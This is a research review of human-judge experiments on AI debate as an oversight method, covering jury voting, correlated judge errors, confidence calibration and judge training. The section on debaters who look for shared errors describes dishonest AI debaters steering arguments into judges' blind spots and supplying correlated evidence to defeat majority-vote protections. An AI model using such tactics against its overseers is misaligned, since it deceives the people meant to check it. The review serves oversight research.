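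After collecting the data, Carro and colleagues simulated votes by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in any of three experiments. They worked out what each group's majority would have been, and also calculated a vote weighted in proportion to each person's stated confidence. In the weighted vote, one judge with a confidence of 80 would outvote two judges with 40 and 30.

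| Groups of three | Number | Majority vote, before → after debate | Weighted vote, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly grounded judges | 36 | 67% → 83% | 72% → 86% |
| Mostly erroneous judges | 36 | 19% → 42% | 19% → 44% |
| All | 72 | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Both overall improvements are statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But the 19-point gain is the difference between group verdicts before and after the debate, so it combines the effect of the debate with the effect of voting. Counted individually, 43 of the same 216 people moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 15 moved the other way, a net gain of 13 points.

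Voting increased the gain from 13 points to 19 because a majority vote pushes accuracy away from 50% in both directions. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right 43% of the time. If each is right 58% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time. The participants started below 50% and ended above it, so voting lowered their measured accuracy at the start and raised it at the end.

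The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Before the debate, the weighted vote was right in 33 groups and the simple majority in 31. After the debate, the counts were 47 and 45. Weighting therefore added two correct groups each time, and both methods improved by 14 groups after the debate.

These groups would be ideal for measuring inter-judge agreement, but Carro and colleagues do not report how often people who read the same debate gave the same verdict. They give an agreement rate only for pairs of language models instructed to hold opposite beliefs. Readers could calculate the human rate from the released data by counting how many of the 72 groups were unanimous. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, 58.6% of participants were right after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be unanimous 27% of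 the time, and any two of them would agree 51% of the time, which is a low baseline for spotting shared errors.

### When pooling verdicts helps

The standard argument for juries is a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. If jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more accurate than a single juror, and adding jurors brings its accuracy as close to 100% as one likes. For three jurors who are each right with probability p, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

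p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Carro and colleagues report that judges were right 61.3% of the time across their ordinary debate and discussion experiments. With p = 0.613, the formula gives a majority vote of three independent judges an accuracy of 0.230 + 0.436, or about 67%. With fifteen independent judges, the accuracy would be 82%. If the judges always erred together, it would stay at 61.3% for a jury of any size.

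The observed 62.5% lies between these two predictions, close to the one for fully shared errors. This is very weak evidence that judges share errors, because with 72 groups the 95% margin is about 11 points either way, from 51% to 74%. The predictions also depend on the accuracy assumed for a single judge. Some voters came from the third experiment, where judges were less accurate. At the overall accuracy of 58.6%, three independent judges should reach 62.8%, almost exactly the observed result. Distinguishing a five-point gain from no gain would take roughly 600 groups.

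The split between grounded and erroneous judges is more informative because it identifies something the judges in each group had in common. Across the three experiments, about 70% of grounded judges were right after the debate, compared with 44% of erroneous judges. Condorcet's theorem works in reverse for the erroneous judges, because when jurors are more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is less likely to be right than a single juror, and adding more jurors lowers the chance further.

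The table below applies the formula to these two accuracies, assuming that judges' errors are independent apart from the effect of their starting belief. All members of a sorted jury share the same starting belief, which is correct in half of the juries. Mixed juries are split between the two beliefs as evenly as an odd number of judges allows.

| Jurors | All grounded | All erroneous | Sorted juries, average | Mixed juries |
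|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 44% | 57% | 57% |
| 3 | 78% | 41% | 60% | 61% |
| 15 | 95% | 32% | 63% | 72% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 11% | 56% | 93% |

The real groups scored 83% and 42%, close to the table's 78% and 41% for three like-minded judges. The match is only approximate because some of the real groups had two members with one belief and one with the other.

Whether jurors share a belief makes very little difference in juries of three but a large difference in juries of 101. Mixed juries of 101 are right 93% of the time, while juries formed by sorting the same people by belief do slightly worse than a single judge. This is because a large sorted jury almost always returns the answer most of its members favour, and half of these juries favour the wrong one.

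This is hard to detect from agreement rates. On the same figures, two randomly chosen members of a sorted jury would agree 54% of the time, compared with 51% for two judges drawn from the whole pool. An experimenter would need a large sample to detect that three-point difference, even though the shared belief that causes it removes all the benefit of a 101-person jury.

Juries should therefore help when most potential jurors would answer correctly after hearing the debate and the rest would make mistakes for different reasons. If most people share a misconception that the debate does not correct, adding jurors from the same population makes a wrong verdict more likely. An experimenter with an answer key can tell which situation applies, but someone supervising an AI system on a question with no known answer cannot. Choosing jurors who start with different beliefs offers some protection if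 the supervisor knows which beliefs matter.

### Discussion among judges

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether discussion between human raters, pooling their ratings, or weighting the ratings by confidence would improve the training of AI models. As a reason discussion might help, it cites a 2018 study by Joaquín Navajas and colleagues, who found that brief conversations in small groups improved a crowd's accuracy.

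Carro and colleagues directly tested the effect of discussion among judges. Two to four judges read the same debate and each gave a verdict, then joined a chat room with one of the researchers. The researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to contribute and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. The judges did not have to reach a consensus, and each gave a final verdict alone.

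Accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after. These percentages are consistent with 80 and then 79 correct judges out of 127. Six people switched to the right statement and seven switched away from it. Because so few people changed their minds, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about six points either way, or somewhat more if people in the same room influenced one another. The result rules out a large benefit but not a gain of three or four points. The judges' confidence rose by about five points on a 100-point scale.

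One reason discussion might not help is that the judges had no new information to share. They had all read the same transcript, and the instructions forbade them to look anything up. A fellow judge can still point out a missed argument, and missed arguments were a common cause of wrong verdicts in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. But each side in Carro's debates wrote at most 300 words, so there was less to overlook. Discussion might be more useful after a long debate, or if judges had studied different parts of the evidence.

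The type of question may matter too. Carro and colleagues note that most research on the wisdom of crowds concerns numerical estimates. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their average can be closer to the truth than either guess. A choice between two statements has no midpoint, so when two judges disagree, their joint answer has to be the one that one of them chose, and it may be the wrong one.

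Carro and colleagues also tried a hybrid version in which one person deliberated with two language models told to defend opposite statements. For the human judge, this was much like reading a second, shorter debate. Accuracy among the human judges rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference of three people out of 105, which was not statistically significant.

It is unclear whether discussion made the judges agree more often, because the researchers report the accuracy of the rooms of people but not how often their members agreed. If judges who talk tend to adopt the majority view in their room, their final votes are no longer independent, and counting them improves accuracy less. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in their voting analysis by using the verdicts people gave before entering the chat.

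### Debaters who look for shared errors

In AI training, debaters would be rewarded for winning, so they would learn to cause the mistakes that judges are prone to make. The calculations so far leave this out. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, is about this problem. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk. In a talk on the same subject, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. He proposed "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. Consistent with the calculations above, he warned that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

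A small weakness that all jurors share becomes much more serious if debaters can steer debates toward it. Suppose 15 jurors are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 0.4% of debates. Now suppose 1% of questions fall in a blind spot where every juror is wrong, and jurors err just rarely enough elsewhere to keep their individual accuracy at 80%. Without steering, the majority is still wrong in only 1.3% of debates, and agreement between two jurors rises only from 68% to 69%. But if debaters learn to move a fifth of their debates into the blind spot, the jury will be wrong in at least a fifth of debates, and unanimously wrong in those that fall in the blind spot.

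*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* makes a similar argument about a debate protocol that takes a majority vote over repeated estimates of the same fact. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of estimates. The post describes how a dishonest debater could supply evidence with correlated errors, which the judge would have no way to distinguish from independent evidence. The majority vote then loses this protection against failure.

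In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, looked for a way to make the protocol tolerate such errors. He starts from the theoretical model of debate as an enormous calculation that consults a person at many points. Nobody can run the whole calculation, so the debaters argue over which steps matter, and the person answers only a few small questions. Asking a question again will expose random errors, but a systematic error will produce the same wrong answer each time, so the calculation has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

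Irving assumes that the person is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In his remedy, one debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all possible questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice can win even after Bob marks answers, her argument does not depend on any small set of answers being right. Bob could have marked the answers the person actually got wrong, so those errors cannot be why she won. If her case rests on one human answer, Bob can defeat her by marking that question, whether or not the answer was correct. If she has several separate lines of support, he may be unable to mark enough questions to break them all. The drawback is that Alice also loses when she defends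 a true statement for which only a fragile argument exists.

Bob's choice covers far too many questions to list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy, whenever a question comes up, whether Bob would mark it. Testing the copy on random questions would show whether it marks too many. He acknowledges that the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

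It is harder to decide which questions the fraction ε refers to. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally see, but trained debaters could ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Researchers could instead count errors among the questions trained debaters ask, since they can observe those questions. They would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong on them, and the debaters have a strong incentive to make that assumption false.

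In the comments on the post, one reader asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no answer key. The same reader offered a pessimistic analogy in which the person is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If Bob can choose his questions after hearing the topic, he can mark every question relevant to that program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle.

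A reply in the comments gave two ways to choose ε. In areas where larger teams with more expertise and time can produce better answers, comparing ordinary judgements with theirs gives some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. The other way is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, which the reply concedes "isn't amazing". Neither method solves the problem in the analogy. To stop Bob from marking everything relevant to one program, ε would have to be smaller than that tiny fraction, and the protocol would then protect against almost no human error.

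Checking judges against a larger team can reveal mistakes that come from haste or lack of knowledge, because the larger team does not make them. But the check, like a jury, would miss a mistake that everyone makes. The close match between the team and the ordinary judges would then look like evidence that both are reliable.

No experiment has yet tested a human jury against debaters trained to mislead it. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments used a model with no special training for the task and argued for statements the researchers assigned, so they could not learn which claims these judges tended to get wrong. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about average cases rather than worst cases.

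## Confidence, feedback and calibration training

When a group weights votes by confidence, a stated 80% needs to mean roughly the same thing from every judge. Equally accurate judges can differ a lot in how much confidence they report. If one reports 95% after nearly every debate and another reports 70%, the first judge's vote usually gets more weight even though both are right equally often.

### Measuring calibration

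Expected calibration error is a common measure of how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers sort verdicts into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its verdicts that were right. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin, and a score of zero is perfect.

Take a judge who says 95% every time and is right 80% of the time. The calibration error is 0.15, and the Brier score is:

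0.8 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.002 + 0.1805 = 0.1825

If the same judge had reached the same verdicts but reported 80% confidence every time, the Brier score would have been 0.16 and the calibration error zero.

The Brier score also reflects how well a judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, which calibration error does not measure. A judge who says 80% after every debate may be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings don't show which verdicts are more likely to be right. Another judge might say 95% in half of the debates and 65% in the other half, and be right exactly that often in each. If the first judge is right 80% of the time, both have the same accuracy and a calibration error of zero, but the second has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.1375 compared with 0.16.

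Calibration training could therefore make judges' confidence more alike while leaving them just as likely to disagree about who won. Percent agreement and kappa would stay the same because they count only verdicts, but the winner might change if the judges' probabilities are averaged. Suppose one judge puts 95% on answer A, while two others put 70% on answer B and so 30% on A. The average probability for A is 52%, and A wins. If training lowers the first judge's confidence to 80%, the average falls to 47% and B wins, although no judge has changed their verdict.

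Calibration can affect the verdicts themselves when judges decide how long a debate lasts. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 points from a judge's score for each extra round. Under this rule, a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to raise their confidence by even two percentage points. A judge who feels 99.5% sure should stop, because complete certainty would gain them less than 0.05 points. If judges who feel that sure are often wrong, they will stop too early. Michael and colleagues found that judges did often stop too early, and suggested that the scoring didn't account for the effort of judging another round, but overconfidence would have the same effect.

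### Calibration under each protocol

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' final probabilities had a calibration error of 0.11 in human debate and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three settings. Sample size explains a little of the difference. When a bin holds few verdicts, its accuracy can differ from the stated confidence by chance, and these differences don't cancel out across bins because the measure ignores their direction. If verdicts were spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, perfectly calibrated judges would still have an expected error of about 0.06 over the 154 human debates and 0.08 over the 76 GPT-4 consultancies.

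The points judges lost under the logarithmic scoring rule are another way to assess their confidence. The table below compares these losses with what a judge would have lost by stating the panel's overall accuracy (84% in human debate, for example) every time. The fourth column removes the largest possible penalty for extra rounds, to leave only the effect of the probabilities judges stated.

| Setting | Calibration error | Average points lost | Lost through stated probabilities (at least) | Lost by always stating the panel's accuracy |
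|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | 0.16 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.17 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Judges would have lost fewer points in every setting by always giving the same well-chosen confidence. In every setting except human debate, they would even have done better on average by saying 50% at the start and stopping, which loses exactly one point. Their confidence may still have carried information, because the logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points, so a few such verdicts can outweigh many good ones.

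Michael and colleagues drew calibration curves using the probabilities from every turn. Judges were overconfident in the 90–100% range in all four settings, which fits their mistakes at high confidence. Below 90%, they were overconfident in human consultancy but underconfident in human debate.

Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident in debate. The confidence scale stopped at 95%, which limited how overconfident a judge could appear. Brier scores were lower in debate than in consultancy and varied less from judge to judge. These scores depend on accuracy as well as confidence, so the smaller variation is not separate evidence that debate makes judges' confidence more alike. For example, if two judges always report 85% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 75%, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.20.

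Most of the improvement in the average Brier score under debate could have come from judges being right more often, without any change in how they assigned confidence. Accuracy was ten points higher in debate than in consultancy, while judges were only slightly more confident. Comparing each judge's average confidence with their accuracy would show which judges tend to be overconfident or underconfident, and whether debate narrows those differences.

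Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured confidence before and after each session. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. The average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

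Accuracy explains only about 0.03 of the 0.10 difference in final Brier scores between debate and consultancy. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, and would have scored 0.21 and 0.24 if they had stated those percentages every time. The rest of the difference comes from how judges assigned confidence. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence in the wrong answer rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate.

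Even after debate, the judges in this experiment were overconfident, most of all when their confidence was above 80%. Some of the measured error may come from the 0-to-100 rating scale. On a true-or-false question, someone who thinks their answer has a 30% chance of being right should choose the other answer, so a rating of 30 presumably means "not very sure". If the Brier calculation treats it as a 30% probability, judges who use the low end of the scale will seem badly calibrated only because they understood the question differently. A scale labelled from 50% ("guessing") to 100% ("certain") would avoid this.

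### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A supervisor who can't check answers could act on confident verdicts and send the rest for more work. In static debates, Khan and colleagues found that discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of all verdicts and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. About 77% of the discarded verdicts must have been right, although the judges had put less than 75% confidence in each. The judges were therefore underconfident about these verdicts, but the verdicts they were more confident in were still right more often.

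Michael and colleagues saw a smaller gain in accuracy at high confidence. In human debate, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. A supervisor who took that confidence literally would expect at most one mistake in 20, but about one in eight of these verdicts was wrong.

Carro and colleagues also found that confident verdicts were more reliable. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the most confident 27.6% of judgements, which leaves about 56% for the others. Each judge read only one debate, so this could mean that people who tend to be confident were better judges, or that people were more confident when the debate was clearer. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges gave about 45 verdicts each, enough to compare each judge's confident verdicts with their less confident ones.

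The distinction matters when a supervisor applies the same confidence cut-off to every judge. Suppose two judges are both right 85% of the time, but one is cautious and never reports confidence above 70%. A cut-off of 75% would discard all of the cautious judge's verdicts and keep many of the other's, although the two are equally accurate. The supervisor could avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each judge, such as one that keeps the half of their verdicts they are most confident in, but could then no longer use the filter to identify a judge who is generally unreliable.

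Confidence before a debate also predicts how much judges gain from it. Carro and colleagues report that judges who began with lower confidence benefited more. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues points the same way. They give the final accuracy for three levels of initial confidence, along with the share of right answers that became wrong and of wrong answers that became right. Working backwards from these gives the approximate accuracy before the debate:

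| Confidence before the debate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | about 57% | 76.7% | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40–70) | about 56% | 66.7% | 20.2% | 50.0% |
| Strong (70–100) | about 70% | 70.7% | 13.1% | 33.3% |

Judges who started out confident were more accurate than the rest before the debate but hardly improved. Debate corrected only a third of their mistakes, compared with well over half for judges with low confidence. Overconfidence before a debate may therefore reduce accuracy as well as calibration, if it makes people less willing to change a wrong answer. The comparison doesn't prove this, because confident judges may have faced different claims or held stronger beliefs about COVID-19.

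### How researchers trained the judges

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a lot of feedback. While a judge was choosing a probability, a bar graph showed the score they would get if either answer turned out to be right, so a judge about to enter 99% could see how low their score would be if they were wrong. After the debate, the software revealed the correct answer, and the judge filled in a form explaining why they had been right or wrong and rating the soundness of their reasoning.

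The researchers also held regular group sessions to go over debates that had gone wrong. One piece of advice from these sessions was that a judge who was learning little from GPT-4 should consider stopping with low confidence. The sessions began late, when participants already had plenty of experience with human debates, so they mostly discussed consultancy and GPT-4.

A leaderboard ranked judges by average score. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, judges get the best average over many debates by reporting honest probabilities, and the researchers asked participants to aim for that. But a judge who wants to finish first may do better by exaggerating. For example, a judge who is 84% sure in each of eight debates has about a one in four chance of getting them all right. In that case, the judge would lose 0.25 points per debate by reporting 84%, but less than 0.02 by reporting 99%. One mistake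 at 99% would ruin the average, but a competitive judge might take the gamble. Nobody has tested whether the leaderboard contributed to the overconfidence at the top of the scale.

Michael and colleagues did not plot accuracy or calibration against experience, so it's unclear whether the feedback worked. They collected the consultancies and GPT-4 sessions later than many of the human debates, and judges were less well calibrated in those two settings. This suggests that practice with human debates was not enough to make judges well calibrated in other settings. It isn't evidence that feedback did harm, because the settings differed and some judges were new.

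Khan and colleagues deliberately gave less feedback. They withheld the correct answers to hard questions, partly to limit learning during the experiment.

The seven batches of sessions before the main experiment don't give a clear learning curve, because the researchers kept changing the debaters, prompts and questions. A judge who improved between November and December 2023 might have been learning, or might have had better debaters. Calibration over all eight batches combined was comparable to that in the last batch, which gives no sign of a large change. But the last batch supplied 29% of the combined data, which would partly hide any improvement.

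None of these debate experiments randomly assigned judges to receive calibration training or not, so they don't show how training affects the differences between judges. Training could narrow those differences by correcting the most overconfident judges, or widen them if judges who are already comfortable with probabilities learn the most.

Michael and colleagues recommend training anyway. Their plan for using debate is to give skilled judges calibration training and continuous feedback, then train a model judge on their verdicts. That model might learn to predict the probabilities people state and so copy their overconfidence. The researchers also want judges to be able to express doubt when a debate is too complicated to follow. If a judge answers 55% in such a case, neither debater gains much from having confused the judge.

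### Training in forecasting tournaments

The nearest controlled evidence comes from tournaments in which people forecast world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of training or to none. Those given probability training learned to watch for common biases, look for similar past events, and average estimates when they had several. The training improved their calibration and their resolution, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

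*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training over four years of tournaments. The course took less than an hour, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. A proportional improvement would take the score of 0.231 that Rahman and colleagues measured after debate to between 0.206 and 0.217. That gain of 0.014 to 0.025 would be useful for an hour's work, given that the debates themselves improved the score by 0.041. However, this is an average effect and does not show whether training made forecasters more alike.

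The benefit might not carry over to debate. Forecasters can look up how often similar events have happened, which is a large part of what the training teaches. A judge in a QuALITY debate has to decide what happened in an unfamiliar story, for which there is no comparable record. Forecasters also choose their own sources, while a debate judge depends on what two interested parties decide to quote.

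The bigger difference is that debaters are trying to make the judge confident. Practice teaches a judge how far to trust persuasive arguments from the debaters in the practice sessions, and other debaters may differ. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 60% when a person did. A judge who learned to be 87% confident against GPT-4 and stayed that confident against people would have a Brier score of 0.31, worse than the 0.24 they would get by saying 60%. If AI debaters improve during training, judges will need new calibration data as the debaters change, and collecting it requires questions with known answers.

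A randomised trial of judge training would also have to be large. Suppose untrained judges are 84% accurate, report about 85% confidence in each verdict and have an average Brier score of about 0.13. Brier scores vary so much between verdicts that the trial would need nearly 6,000 verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement in the average. Khan and colleagues collected 3,315 verdicts in their main experiment and the seven before it, counting both debates and consultancies.

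The trial could be smaller if trained and untrained judges read the same finished transcripts, because both groups would then judge the same mix of easy and hard debates. If several judges from each group read every transcript, the trial could also compare how often judges within each group agree on the verdict. Researchers would need each judge to see dozens of debates to tell whether training had narrowed the differences in confidence between people.

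## Whether the gains from debate hold across judge pools

Some experiments have found gains from debate when the judges were university debaters, hired annotators or online participants. Others found no overall gain with judges whose backgrounds look fairly similar. Differences between the judges may partly explain the mixed results, but the experiments also differ in what judges could read, who wrote the arguments and what the researchers compared debate with.

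### Two experiments without a gain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges one argument for the right answer to a QuALITY question and one for a wrong answer. People who knew the full text wrote the arguments. The judges were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had limited time to scan the text themselves. They became more accurate when they read short excerpts that a person had picked from the text, but not when they read the arguments.

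A single-turn debate has no replies, which are supposed to expose false arguments. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired professional writers to rebut the original arguments. A writer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose the writer's answer when it was right, and $0.75 when it was wrong.

The researchers also chose their judges more carefully this time. They advertised on the freelancing site Upwork and asked applicants to write a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit as part of their application. They hired 32 of the 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors, and then kept the 16 who answered most accurately in a pilot. These judges had access to the passage and up to five minutes for each judgement. After each question, they saw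 how large a bonus they had earned.

On every question, the judges saw excerpts chosen to support each answer. On some questions they also saw the arguments, and they could always abstain. The researchers tried two bonus schemes. One made it worth abstaining below about 60% confidence, and the other below about 75%. These are the results after the second round:

| Incentive to abstain | Arguments shown | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those who answered |
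|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

With the weak incentive, judges who read arguments were slightly less accurate and more often confidently wrong. With the strong incentive, reading arguments made no difference to accuracy. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Based on its degrees of freedom, the analysis covers only 13 judges, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

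The bonus scheme changed the judges' behaviour much more than the arguments did. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, or because they thought the task was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. Several also admitted choosing the more detailed answer. A pool with different ideas about what the researchers wanted might have abstained at a different rate in the same debates.

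The arguments may have added so little because the comparison group already had the excerpts, and finding the relevant passages is a large part of what a debater does for a judge. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. It was most accurate when debaters could present only quotations, less accurate when they could add arguments, and least accurate when they could present only arguments. The researchers' explanation is that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily in their own words.

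### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested judges who could find out which answer an AI system favoured. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a research recruitment site, and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

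Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments in overall accuracy. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

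In an exploratory analysis, however, participants who had read both sides were significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong. They were also less inclined to follow the model in general. The discussion multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the other group. Someone who started at 50% would therefore end at 74% rather than 83%.

A benefit confined to the model's mistakes is easy to miss in an overall average. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the gain on those questions would be about 16 points. If the model were wrong half the time, the same effect would raise overall accuracy by eight points.

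Zachary Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where all the judges were language models. They tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers instead of an assigned one. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, adding an opponent who argued against that answer had no consistent advantage overall. It helped judges when the preferred answer was wrong but made them do worse when it was right. Recchia's human participants did not seem to do worse in those cases. The benefit when the model was wrong has therefore appeared with both human and language-model judges.

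How much debate gains over consultancy depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Rahman and colleagues report that their judges were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant argue for the right answer, and 37% of the time after hearing one argue for the wrong answer. Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, about ten points more often than they would be with a consultant who is right half the time. If the consultant had been right 70% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, debate and consultancy would have tied. At 75%, consultancy would have been about two points ahead.

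That calculation doesn't make consultancy safer, because judges would still accept most of the wrong answers. It does mean that debate's gain over a consultant who is right half the time can disappear when debate is compared with an ordinary model, whoever the judges are. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with a modern frontier model arguing for the answer it preferred.

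### Knowledge that judges bring with them

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people questioned a single language model before answering, with no debate. The people who used the model did better than both the model alone and people without it, and Bowman and colleagues thought careful questioning had contributed.

Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the results on the factual questions, which came from a collection of exam-style questions called MMLU. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. In the reanalysis, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examining the model had produced the better answers, longer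 conversations should have gone with more correct answers.

People who answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer on the rest can outscore the model without being able to judge an argument. Suppose they know the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. They will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%, nine points above the model. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, they will score 96.5%, only 1.5 points above it.

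Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern in the message counts even if questioning the model helped. The reanalysis was exploratory, and conversation length made no difference on QuALITY questions, where prior knowledge matters least. On topics such as COVID-19, by contrast, some of a judge's apparent skill in judging debates may be prior knowledge, and a pool that knows more will score higher under any protocol.

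In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom the same 48 questions. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but these suggestions did not help. Ten other people searched without any AI assistance.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
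|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | About half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and suggestions | About half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| Web search only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The people who worked alone had nearly the same average score as those who saw GPT-4's answer, but their scores varied more. If everyone had a 73% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 6.4 points over 48 questions. The standard deviation was no higher than that among the people who saw GPT-4's answer, but almost twice as high among those who worked alone. Of the ten who worked alone, two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and another two scored 50% and 58%.

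The assisted participants probably differed less from one another because they relied on the same answers from GPT-4. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their own research, even when that answer was wrong. Relying on the same answers would also make their errors more alike. The comparison is only suggestive, because the group without assistance was small and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people at random.

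### What changed along with the judges

The table below sets the experiments side by side. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Experiment | Judges, selection and training | Judge's access to the source | Debaters | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Mechanical Turk workers | Limited time to scan it | People | No arguments | None |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelancers; most accurate 16 of 32; feedback after each question | Up to five minutes per judgement | People | Same excerpts, no arguments | −3 or 0, depending on bonus scheme |
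| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Online participants; tutorial and comprehension check | No source text; could question the model | GPT-3.5, one argument per side | Questioning the model only | +4, not significant |
| Michael and colleagues | Student debaters and researchers; regular feedback | Quotations only | People | Consultancy | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | Hired annotators; 21 of 30 kept for agreement and clear explanations; feedback on easy questions only | Quotations only | GPT-4-Turbo | Consultancy | +10 |
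| Rahman and colleagues | Online participants; 68 of 650 chosen, half with each set of beliefs | Debaters' citations | GPT-4o | Consultancy | +10 |
| Carro and colleagues | Online participants without expertise; one debate each | None | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same judges before the debate | +16 |

No two of these experiments differ only in their judges. The crowdworkers had access to the text, while the trained judges had to rely on quotations, so the results don't establish that only trained judges can benefit from debate.

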